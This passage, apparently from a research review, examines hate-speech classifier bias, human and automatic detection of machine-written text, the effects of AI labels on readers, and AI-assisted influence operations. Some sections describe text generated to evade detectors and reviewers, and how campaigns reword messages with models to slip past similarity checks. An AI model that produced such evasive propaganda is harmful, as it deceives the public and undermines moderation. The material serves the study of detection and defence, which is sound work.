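| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
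| Average of all 12 | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

HateRoBERTa, a conventional classifier trained on labelled posts, almost stopped working. General-purpose models held up better than the specialised safety models, but the safety models tested were small, and larger versions may do better.

The main test contained no harmless text, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. These figures therefore don't show whether GPT-5-mini recognises veiled hostility or tends to flag any argument about immigration. Some of the examples may also not have been hateful. When three annotators checked 500 examples of each version, a majority accepted 85% of the polite arguments as hateful but only 64% of those with hints and disclaimers. A classifier that always agreed with the majority would flag 64% of the arguments with hints and disclaimers, which is still three times the average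 of 21.2%.

Su and colleagues also gave three models the unstated step in the argument, roughly "these people harm our community". With this addition, one model, Qwen3-4B, flagged 92.4% of the vaguest texts, up from 23.0%. The researchers took this to mean that the models can recognise hate but fail to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it. That seems plausible, but the added sentence is openly hostile and might have triggered a flag without any reasoning.

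Politics and ideology were among the hardest subjects, because hostility towards a group often takes the form of a policy proposal. Moderators face the same difficulty, since a rule strict enough to catch the post about Mill Road could also catch a genuine complaint about the water supply.

### Stereotypes and slanted news

Text can stereotype a group without being hostile. For example, "Asian children are naturally good at maths" is meant as praise. Hartvigsen and colleagues therefore asked their annotators about positive stereotypes in a separate question.

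The best-known stereotype tests measure language models and do not directly test classifiers. CrowS-Pairs, from 2020, has 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, one more stereotyped than the other. A researcher counts how often a model rates the more stereotyped sentence as more probable, which a model with no preference would do about half the time. StereoSet, also from 2020, gives a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless way to complete a sentence. For both tests, crowdworkers wrote the examples, others checked them, and the developers kept those on which most checkers agreed.

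This procedure tends to remove the borderline cases that a moderator would find difficult. It also let through some poor examples. In 2021 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined these and similar benchmarks and found many pairs in which it was unclear what stereotype the sentences expressed, or whether they expressed one. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of stereotypes, and the benchmarks do not test whether the model could find them in other people's posts.

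Detecting slanted news is a different problem and uses different labels. In 2019 Lisa Fan and colleagues published BASIL, a collection of 300 news articles in which annotators marked each biased passage. The labels separate slanted wording from slanted selection of facts, and selection was more common. The earlier example of an article on a new bypass, which quotes three opponents and no supporters, is slanted by selection. No single sentence in it is biased, so a classifier that processes one sentence at a time cannot detect the slant. Detecting it would require information about who else the reporter could have quoted.

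Slanted wording is easier to detect, but people often disagree about it. For BABE, a dataset from 2021, Timo Spinde and colleagues had trained annotators label 3,700 sentences from news articles as biased or not. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This was roughly twice the figure for crowdworkers on an earlier dataset. The best classifier had an F1 of 0.804. Because the annotators often disagreed, some of its apparent errors are probably sentences that another group would have labelled differently.

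### Dialect, group names and language

Offensive-text classifiers also make more mistakes on text by some groups than by others. Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets were correlated with features of African American English. Models trained on these datasets learned the correlation and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was written in that dialect or by someone who identified as African American. According to *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), Sap et al. found false positive rates of up to 46% for the dialect.

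Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found the same racial bias in all five, so one careless group of labellers cannot explain it. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, still found bias in a popular open-source model, which on average scored text in African American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity as text in standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate".

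Ghimire argues that the harm comes mainly from the threshold. Suppose a sentence scores 0.30 in standard English and its dialect equivalent scores 1.8 times as much, or 0.54. With a threshold of 0.5, the platform removes only the dialect version, even though it applies the same rule to everyone.

Commercial services have related faults. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them, from OpenAI, Jigsaw, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, with more than five million queries. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. They flagged too much harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people and missed too much implied hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI and Amazon did slightly better than the others.

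Shen and colleagues looked for the cause by removing one word at a time from a text and recording how the score changed. The most influential word for each of Perspective, OpenAI's model and TweetHate was "gay". This sensitivity can produce many false positives. In a later test by Becker and colleagues, Perspective rightly flagged 87 texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508, including one that called gay people "awesome". The original study's results did not show this fault, and Becker and colleagues attributed it to their own thresholds. They had chosen these to give each detector its best overall F1, but such a threshold can still perform very badly for one group.

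Differences between languages are just as large. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Other researchers found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A platform that used one threshold worldwide would have left Hindi speakers exposed to abuse and removed harmless posts by German speakers.

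### Why classifiers flag people who object to hate

Counter-speech is a reply that challenges a hateful remark. A reply such as "Stop calling our neighbours vermin" has to mention or describe the insult, so it contains words that the classifier has learned to associate with abuse. If a thread had 100 comments that call a group vermin and 100 that quote them to object, a classifier with the rates in HateCheck would remove nearly all the insults and about 84 of the objections.

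Reclaimed words are even harder to classify. The same sentence containing a slur may express affection or pride between members of a group but be an insult when an outsider uses it. Perspective and most similar services score a text without information about its author or audience, so they have to give both uses the same score, and more training on isolated sentences cannot fix this.

The 2025 audit found that all five services still flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs. These errors are unfair to the writers, much like a false accusation of using a machine to write the text, and they remove some of the opposition to hate from the discussion.

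### Whose judgement the labels record

Many of these errors begin with the labellers. Labellers were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when Sap et al. told them it was probably in African American English. The text was the same, so part of the original bias must have come from labellers misjudging the dialect.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared toxicity ratings with the raters' identities and beliefs. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), raters with more racist beliefs tended to judge anti-Black language leniently and African American English harshly. Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to these raters' scores than to other raters' scores.

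A majority vote can hide such differences. Suppose a joke offends 80% of the people it is about and 20% of everyone else. If one labeller in ten belongs to the group, only 26% of labellers will object, and the joke will be labelled harmless in the training data. If half the labellers belonged to the group, 50% would object.

Benchmarks differ in how much of this disagreement they contain. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people could not agree on when a joke is hateful, and at least four of five annotators confirmed the label for 99.4% of their first set of sentences. Agreement varies more in HateBench, where the labellers' alpha was 0.951 for GPT-3.5's texts but only 0.610 for those of OPT, an older and less coherent model. Seven of the eight detectors also had a lower F1 on OPT's texts than on GPT-3.5's, perhaps because unclear text is hard for both people and software to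 classify.

One reply is that policies and labels can be explicit and can vary between communities. A support forum for gay teenagers could allow members to use reclaimed words about themselves, while a newspaper's comment section could ban the same words. With a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, each could apply its own rule without retraining the model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues also want developers to define toxicity together with the people affected, publish who did the labelling, and record disagreement between groups. A score could then show how many people would find a post offensive, whereas current scores mainly show how sure the model is.

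This is a good answer to the complaint that one company decides what counts as offensive for everyone, but it addresses the errors less fully. Whoever writes the policy now decides what is offensive, and few operators track changes to their prompts, so a forum's definition could drift as Perspective's scores did. An exception for reclaimed words also helps little if the model lacks information about who is speaking. To supply it, a platform would have to process more personal information about its users, including members of the groups most exposed to abuse. OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard reports good accuracy on the company's own policies, but no results by dialect or group.

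### Abuse and disinformation

Abuse and disinformation sometimes overlap. Shen and colleagues note that people sent journalists 19,253 anti-Semitic tweets during the 2016 US presidential campaign. An offensive-text classifier can help when a disinformation campaign tries to intimidate reporters or election officials, or spreads a false story that openly attacks a minority. It can flag such posts even when no one knows who wrote them or whether the story is true.

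Much disinformation is polite, however. The two invented posts about the polls closing early contain no rude words, so even a perfect offensive-text classifier would not flag them. The SoftHateBench results suggest that many classifiers would also miss a false story presented as a reasonable concern about safety or water, although Su and colleagues tested for hostility and did not check whether the claims were true.

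A platform that relied on such a filter could even remove corrections. A resident might answer an abusive rumour with "Stop calling our neighbours vermin, the polls are open to everyone until eight". The reply is accurate, but the filter may delete it because it repeats the insult, and leave up the polite but false notice that the polls close at noon.

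## Experiments with readers

Software that flags machine-written text helps the public only if people cannot recognise it themselves and the warning changes what they believe or do. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly in separate experiments.

### How well people recognise machine writing

Most people do little better than guessing when they try to recognise machine-generated text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in which 4,600 people judged self-introductions and were right 50–52% of the time. In other experiments, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Professional experience with student writing doesn't seem to help much either. In one study reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones.

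A few readers are far better at spotting machine-written text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Four of the readers never used language models for writing. They caught 56.7% of the machine-written articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Their average confidence was nevertheless 4.0 out of 5.

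The other five readers frequently used models to write or edit. On the same 60 articles, they caught 92.7% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human-written ones. They then read four more sets of 60, including articles that a model had paraphrased or written to avoid detection. The table shows the share of machine-written articles that the readers and some detectors caught.

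| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, written to evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five readers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Weakest of the five | 86.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 76.7% | 46.7% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 93.3% | 60.0% | 73.3% | 6.7% |

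The majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, which was machine-written but labelled human. It flagged none of the 150 human articles, although with a sample of that size the real false positive rate could still be as high as 2%. Individual readers were less reliable. One wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude set, and another flagged 23% of those in the last set. Even an editor who is good at spotting machine text should therefore get a second opinion.

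These results show that very good readers exist but not how common they are. One of the first five people Russell and colleagues hired was nearly perfect, and they recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The articles were also much longer than most social media posts. Such readers are too expensive for routine screening. At $2 per reader per article, having five readers vote on each of a million articles would cost $10 million, far more than an automatic detector.

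### What the best readers notice

Russell and colleagues asked readers to explain every judgement in writing. The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%.

The inexperienced readers also looked at vocabulary, but they treated any unusual or fancy word as a sign of a machine. The experienced readers knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed that models often used "not only … but also" and lists of exactly three things, and that everyone quoted in a machine-written article tended to sound the same. The inexperienced readers expected people to write more correctly than models, while the experienced readers expected the opposite. Small mistakes were in fact more common in the human articles. The inexperienced readers also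 attributed neutral prose to machines, which led to many false alarms.

Each experienced reader relied on a different mix of cues. Only one paid attention to names, even though 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones mentioned someone named Emily or Sarah. This variety helps explain why the majority vote was so accurate. If five readers were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be wrong on fewer than 1% of articles.

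For the hardest set, Russell and colleagues turned the readers' own cues into a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone using it. Four of the five readers still caught most of them. The fifth did not, having come to treat contractions and slang, which o1-pro used often, as signs of a human writer. Readers also wrongly flagged some human articles, and 31% of their explanations in those cases mentioned vocabulary, usually because the writer had used a word like "delve".

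People can learn to detect machine-generated text if they find out when they are wrong. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Many began with mistaken ideas about how stiff or readable machine text would be, and explicit feedback helped correct them. Spending time online may not have the same effect. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes evidence that exposure to a mixture of human and machine text does not improve detection and may make machine text seem more human. That would fit Russell and colleagues' results, since people scrolling through a feed usually don't know which sentences came from a model, whereas people who write with one do.

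### Results from JudgeGPT

Loth, Kappes and Pahl run JudgeGPT, a website where volunteers read news fragments and rate how machine-like and, separately, how fake each one seems. In 2026 they published several analyses of the growing collection of ratings. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth and colleagues found no significant difference between the ratings of human and machine text, and concluded that people cannot reliably tell the two kinds of text apart.

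That conclusion agrees with most earlier work, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so if participants saw them in that proportion, only around 46 of the 2,318 judgements were about human text. With so few judgements of human text, the experiment could easily miss a modest ability to tell the two kinds apart. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, because 1,054 participants who each judged at least five fragments would have made at least 5,270 judgements.

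*Interrupting the Chain* reports that participants recognised 58.4% of machine text. The experiment included so little human text that this could reflect either some skill or just a habit of answering "machine". Participants identified 58.6% of false machine-written fragments as machine-written, but only 44.6% of true ones. They may be treating a doubtful story as a sign of machine authorship, the same confusion between origin and falsity that has spoiled some detectors.

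Participants who took longer than the median of 34 seconds judged both origin (56.4%, compared with 47.8%) and truth (74.1%, compared with 67.3%) more accurately. Their accuracy on fake news fell from 71.2% in the first ten fragments to 60.9% in fragments 21–30, while their accuracy on origin stayed at about 56%. Both findings are exploratory. Slower readers may have been more careful people, and those who reached the thirtieth fragment may not have been typical of those who started.

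Two results changed as the data grew. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an early analysis of 918 ratings, found that GPT-4's text seemed far more human than that of other models, but in *Can Humans Tell?* all six models scored near the middle of the scale. Both papers also found that people who said they were familiar with fake news judged more accurately. In *Interrupting the Chain*, such people were more suspicious but hardly more accurate. A campaign to make the public more alert to machine text might therefore only make people doubt more of what they read.

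### What a label does to belief

Since most readers cannot recognise machine text, a label would tell them something new. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested how readers respond to such labels in two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. In the first, each person saw 16 headlines in the format of a Facebook post. Half were true and half false, and ChatGPT had written half of each. Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and others said how likely they were to share them.

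Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average, compared with 9.33 points for labelling a false headline as false. The AI label had a similar effect on true headlines, false headlines and human-written headlines labelled by mistake, so it did little to help readers tell true from false. A platform that labelled both the accurate turnout report from Ellery County and the false notice about the polls would reduce belief in both by about the same amount.

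The second experiment suggests that this is because people assume the label means no journalist was involved. Some participants read a definition of "AI-generated" before they saw the headlines. The label had no significant effect on those who were told that AI had only polished a journalist's article, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. When participants were told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did with no definition. If so, a newsroom that uses a model only to tidy its prose would lose some trust because of a misunderstanding.

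*Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in China in which 433 people rated eight machine-written posts about health, half of them false. A red warning that software had detected AI made the correct posts less credible and the false ones more credible. The warning may have made the false posts seem technically authoritative. It may also have just made readers less certain, which would move both sets of ratings towards the middle, because Lin and Zhang had chosen correct posts that scored above 3.5 out of 5 in a pretest and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5.

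### Belief and persuasion

Disinformation often tries to change people's opinions, and labelling text as AI-generated may do less to prevent that. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants then read a message by GPT-4o in favour of the policy and gave their views again. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some were not told who wrote it.

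Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people who saw it believed it. The 95% confidence interval for the label's effect on support, compared with no label, ran from a 1.7-point decrease to a 2.0-point increase, so the label probably removed less than a fifth of the message's effect.

This is consistent with the headline experiments, because believing a claim is different from being persuaded by an argument. Readers can't check a claim like "Ellery County turnout rose to 61%" on the spot, so who wrote it matters. When they read an argument for paying student athletes, they can weigh the reasons themselves, and those reasons are no worse if a machine thought of them.

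Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. A label crediting the article to ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it. The experiment had no comparison group that didn't read the article, so it is unclear whether the article persuaded anyone.

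The distinction cannot explain all the results, because Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant effect on perceived accuracy. Their label described the model as an expert, which may have reassured people. They also planned the study to detect a three-point change in support, so it could have missed an effect on accuracy as small as Altay and Gilardi's. Studies of arguments do not all agree either. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still change their minds after reading it, which is why Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after.

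### Whether unlabelled text gains trust

No platform can label every machine-written post, and readers may assume that unlabelled posts are human-written or true. Research on fact-checking gives some reason to expect this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes the "implied truth effect", in which items without a warning gain credibility when others carry one, even if researchers explain how the labelling works.

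The clearest evidence on AI labels comes from images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or altered images, and labelled three of those six for some participants. The labels made the labelled images seem less authentic and the unlabelled ones slightly more authentic, with the second effect about a fifth the size of the first. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same kind of effect on unlabelled content in two experiments on political news posts with 11,044 people.

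Altay and Gilardi tested for a spillover with headlines and found no significant one in either experiment. In their second experiment, the label's direct effect was 0.11 points on a six-point scale, so a spillover a fifth as large would be about 0.02 points. They estimated the spillover at 0.04 points, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. This is compatible with a spillover of 0.02 points or with none, so it doesn't show that text is different.

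Even a small spillover could matter because it applies to so many posts. If text behaves like the images, and each unlabelled post gains a fifth of what each labelled post loses, the total gain would exceed the total loss once readers saw more than five unlabelled machine-written posts for every labelled one. OpenAI's watermark checker, which detects 17% of edited passages, would leave about five unlabelled for each one it caught. The real spillover would probably depend on how many labels people see, which this calculation ignores.

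### From surveys to real feeds

Participants in these experiments are unusually attentive. Altay and Gilardi paid people to rate 16 headlines in about six minutes, and asking someone how accurate a headline is already encourages them to think about it. Gallegos and colleagues dropped 124 people who failed an attention check. On a phone, many users would scroll past a label without noticing it, so its effect would probably be smaller.

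Most participants also saw a message or a label only once, while an influence operation can repeat a claim for months. Repeated labels might teach people to distrust an account, or people might stop noticing them, as they do with cookie banners. A short survey cannot show which is more likely, or whether people who say they would share a post would actually do so.

The experiments also did not show readers who the messages came from. Altay and Gilardi showed headlines without a news outlet, Lin and Zhang removed user names, likes and comments, and Pawelczyk and colleagues blurred the account names. This isolates the effect of the label, but it leaves out much of what people use to decide whom to trust. A resident of Ellery County who gets the false polling hours from a neighbour may believe the neighbour regardless of the label.

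Most of these experiments on text date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were less familiar. Wang and colleagues told half of their participants about generative AI before they read the article. The label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points among those people and by roughly 0.24 among the others. As people get used to machine-written text, labels may lose much of their modest effect.

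## Machine-written text in real disinformation

Even a perfect detector or label would make little difference if propagandists rarely used language models, or if hardly anyone read the results. To investigate this, some researchers run origin detectors over large collections of real posts and count the posts flagged as machine-written. Others study particular campaigns that have already been exposed.

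### How many fact-checked posts a machine wrote

In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) looked for machine-written posts in MultiClaim, a multilingual collection of social media posts that match claims professional fact-checkers have reviewed. They built two detectors by retraining the same open-weight model, Gemma 2, on different sets of labelled texts. They counted a post as machine-written only if one detector gave it a probability of 1.0 and the other gave it more than 0.

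By this rule, the detectors flagged 0.93% of the posts from 2021, 1.85% of those from 2023 and 2.15% of those from 2024 (up to March). ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the largest rise was in 2023.

To estimate how often the rule flagged texts correctly, Macko and colleagues ran it on five benchmarks containing texts of known origin. In the worst case, 93% of the flagged texts were machine-written. They applied that rate to the 1.85% of 2023 posts that the rule had flagged and concluded that models had written or modified at least 1.7% of that year's posts.

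But precision depends on how common machine-written text is. Machine-written texts made up half of the worst benchmark, the one behind the 93%, and between 51% and 89% of the other four. On the worst benchmark, the detectors caught 69% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 4.8% of human-written ones. With the same error rates, precision would be about 23% in a collection where 2% of posts are machine-written.

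The true precision on MultiClaim must be better than that, because a false positive rate of 4.8% would have produced far more flags than the detectors raised. The 2021 posts give a more useful estimate. Few people had a good language model at the time, so most of the flags from that year were probably mistakes, which would put the false positive rate on this material at 0.93% or a little less. (Macko and colleagues note that some early flags may instead come from older software such as machine translators.) If F is the share of posts flagged and b the share that are machine-written, then

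$$F=b\times\text{TPR}+(1-b)\times\text{FPR}\quad\text{and so}\quad b=\frac{F-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

The true positive rate was 50% on a benchmark of social media posts and 74% on a benchmark of news articles. The table shows the formula applied to the 1.85% flagged in 2023.

| Assumption about the 2021 flags | Detector catches 50% | Detector catches 74% |
|---|---|---|
| All were mistakes | 1.9% | 1.3% |
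| All were right, and the detector makes no false positives | 3.7% | 2.5% |

The first row is closer to the truth if models wrote little in 2021. It is near the published 1.7% because the detectors flag some human posts and miss many machine-written ones, and these errors roughly cancel. Saying "at least" 1.7% is still unjustified, since 1.3% is quite possible. For 2024, the same assumptions give 1.7% to 2.5%.

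Individual flags are much less reliable than the total. The collection has about 25,000 posts for each year from 2021 to 2023, so the detectors flagged roughly 230 posts in 2021 and 460 in 2023. If all the 2021 flags were mistakes and the detectors made as many mistakes in 2023, a platform that removed every post flagged in 2023 would have removed about 230 written by people.

The rise in flagged posts is firmer evidence than their level, because 230 extra flags is far more than chance would produce and a constant false positive rate cannot explain an increase. However, a change in the mix of platforms could explain it. The detectors flagged 0.64% of posts from X (formerly Twitter), 1.29% of those from Facebook and 1.5% of those from Instagram. If fact-checkers drew more of their later examples from Facebook and Instagram, the total would have risen without any change in how people write.

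Macko and colleagues also looked at each detector's average score, which does not depend on a threshold. Between 2021 and 2023, one detector's average rose from 0.04 to 0.05 and the other's from 0.27 to 0.36. From this they estimated that models had generated at least 1.5% or 15% of the 2023 posts, depending on the detector. Both increases support the trend, but the estimates differ tenfold, so the actual share remains uncertain. The second detector's average was already 0.27 for posts from before ChatGPT, so its scores cannot usefully be read as probabilities.

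### Election posts, true and false

The steepest rise came in a sample of posts on X about the 2024 US election. The detectors flagged 0.44% of the posts in January and 2.39% in November, and each month's sample had 8,700 to 10,000 posts. If every January flag was a mistake and the false positive rate stayed the same, models wrote between 2.6% and 3.9% of the November posts.

That second condition is doubtful. The January figure is less than half of the 0.93% for fact-checked posts from 2021, so the false positive rate varies with the material, and it may also vary between months. The November sample stops on the 6th, the day after the vote, and people probably post differently in the last days of a campaign. The study is also inconsistent about when the posts begin, since a table dates the collection from May but the monthly results start in January.

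A machine-written election post is not necessarily disinformation. In datasets labelled for truth, the detectors flagged only a slightly larger share of false items than of true ones. In a set of English news articles about US elections from 2023, they flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones. If the set had equal numbers of each, about 56% of flagged articles would be fake, compared with 50% of all articles. In MultiClaim, they flagged 1.36% of the posts rated false and 0.76% of those rated true, but the second figure represents only six posts out of 786. Macko and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that models write significantly more disinformation than legitimate text.

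### Finding a campaign instead of a post

A false positive rate of 1% is a serious problem when judging a single post, but matters much less when looking for a pattern across many posts. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, scores individual messages with an origin detector, then combines the scores by user, period and topic to find "micro-campaigns".

Suppose, for example, that 40 posts about polling hours in the fictional Ellery County appear within an hour, and that the detector wrongly flags 1% of human posts. If people wrote all 40, it should flag none or perhaps one. If it flags 12, something unusual is going on, even though any particular flag could be wrong. Grouping the posts by account and topic then helps to explain the burst. Twelve flagged posts from three new accounts look more like an operation than 12 from residents with long posting histories,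 and a topic that nobody mentioned the day before is more suspicious than one people discuss every week.

To test the method, Grimme mixed GPT-generated messages into real streams of posts, so that the results could be checked against known machine-written text. Of the detectors, a RoBERTa classifier scored single messages best, and the combined scores showed clear patterns from the artificial campaigns. Grimme also applied the method to real data from the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-generated content and signs of coordination across users, time windows and emerging topics.

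The election result agrees with the rise that Macko and colleagues found using other detectors, which makes it less likely that one detector's quirks produced it. But nobody knows which of the real election posts belonged to campaigns, so nobody can count the mistakes. A similar burst would appear if supporters all asked a chatbot to sharpen their posts after a televised debate, or if 40 residents quoted the same official notice and the detector misclassified it.

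Other methods ignore the question of machine authorship and look for coordination directly. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes one for finding "CopyPasta", campaigns that post nearly the same message many times:

1. Software turns each original tweet into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It compares every pair of tweets and links those with a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 is the maximum.
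3. A clustering program divides the resulting network into groups of closely linked tweets, each of which counts as a campaign.

Among tweets with the hashtag #StopTheSteal, which spread the claim that the 2020 US election was stolen, this procedure found 14,213 campaign tweets. Only 2,276 of them belonged to campaigns of five posts or more. An operator can use a language model to reword every copy, and enough rewording could push the similarity below the 0.9 cut-off. A lower cut-off would catch more of the reworded copies, but also more tweets from people who simply agree with each other.

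Timing and behaviour are harder to disguise. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* examined campaigns on several continents that pose as grassroots movements and found remarkably similar patterns in all of them. Its explanation is that the people running the accounts are doing a job and don't believe in the cause, so many of them put little effort into building distinct personas or varying what they do. The research predates ChatGPT, and those signs have probably weakened since, because a language model can produce personas and fresh wording with little effort. But a campaign still needs its messages to appear together, even when a model writes them.

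*TeleTwin* (2026) sets out a test for this kind of opponent on the messaging service Telegram. Each channel in an artificial campaign borrows the title, description and style of a real one and publishes ten ordinary posts a day, which a model writes in response to that day's real headlines. The channel pushes the campaign's message at only four points in the day. Some of the messages name an invented organisation, such as a relief group that supposedly diverts aid convoys. Others are vague rumours, such as that a new humanitarian corridor will open, and contain no rare name for a detector to match across channels.

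One version of the test adds the campaign to recorded data, so the real channels cannot react to it. In the other, models also simulate the ordinary channels and can forward or restate the campaign's claims. The ordinary posts should hide a campaign from software that looks for shared messages. But they also have a drawback for the operator, because a model writes them too, which gives an origin detector many more texts from the same source.

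### A propaganda site that adopted a model

In 2025 Morgan Wack, Darren Linvill and colleagues published a study of how a language model changed a propaganda site's output and persuasiveness, which counts of flagged posts cannot show. The site, DCWeekly, had ties to Russia, posed as an American news outlet and began using a language model in 2023. It then published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

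This is better evidence of a real benefit than a laboratory test in which researchers write the propaganda, because the operators were working for their own purposes. But it compares a single site over time, and the site's owners may have changed their staff, budget or aims in the same period. The survey measured how articles affected people who had agreed to read them, so it could not show whether the extra articles attracted more readers.

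### What a developer can see

A company that runs a chatbot has evidence that outside researchers lack, because it can see what its users asked for. OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024. By October 2025, it had reported more than 40 networks, a count that covers scams and hacking as well as propaganda (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Brookings published. A higher category means a wider reach. Category 1 is activity on one platform that real people hardly pick up, and Category 3 is activity on several platforms with some spread to real audiences. The table gives the ratings for six operations from the 2025 and 2026 reports.

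| Operation | Apparent origin | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| STORM-2035 (2025) | Iran | 150–350 views for a typical tweet, with no likes, shares or comments |
| Stop News (2025) | Russia | About 5,100 views per YouTube video, with no sign of re-sharing |
| "Tech and Tariffs" (2026) | China | No evidence of meaningful spread |
| International Burke Institute (2026) | Russia | Few views for typical posts, but 10,000–20,000 followers for most of its Telegram channels |
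| "Bogus Bylines" (2026) | Iran | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, and little response to social media comments |
| "Dark Clark" (2026) | Russia | Fact-checks, official denials and a response from a member of the European Parliament |

### The institute with borrowed experts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The users asked in Russian for comments, mostly in English, that gave no linguistic clues to their origin. The comments promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" based in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia.

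The inquiry that exposed this operation began with AI-generated posts on social media, which led to the website and a dozen Telegram channels. OpenAI does not explain how it recognised the posts, and it had account records that a moderator at another company would not have, so the case is weak evidence that detectors available to outsiders would work.

Most of the website would have passed an origin detector. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One was copied from the Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation, and attributed to an Australian professor of food science. The scholarship was real and its claims may well have been accurate, but the website lied about who had written it and for whom. An origin detector, a falsity detector checking the article's claims and an offensive-text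 classifier would all fail to detect that.

People exposed the institute by asking its listed affiliates about it. The list included at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Brandt, who works there, reports that none of them had heard of the institute. Another clue was an article about Germany that mentioned "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because someone had run a Slavic text through a translator that left the word for "traffic light" untranslated.

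The institute denies the accusation. The Jerusalem Post reports that the institute "strongly rejects" an article in the French newspaper *Le Monde* that called it a "real-fake Israeli think tank". OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category 3. Its Telegram following is the main reason to take its reach seriously, but a follower count doesn't show how many followers are real or how many people read a post.

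### Forged letters and invented journalists

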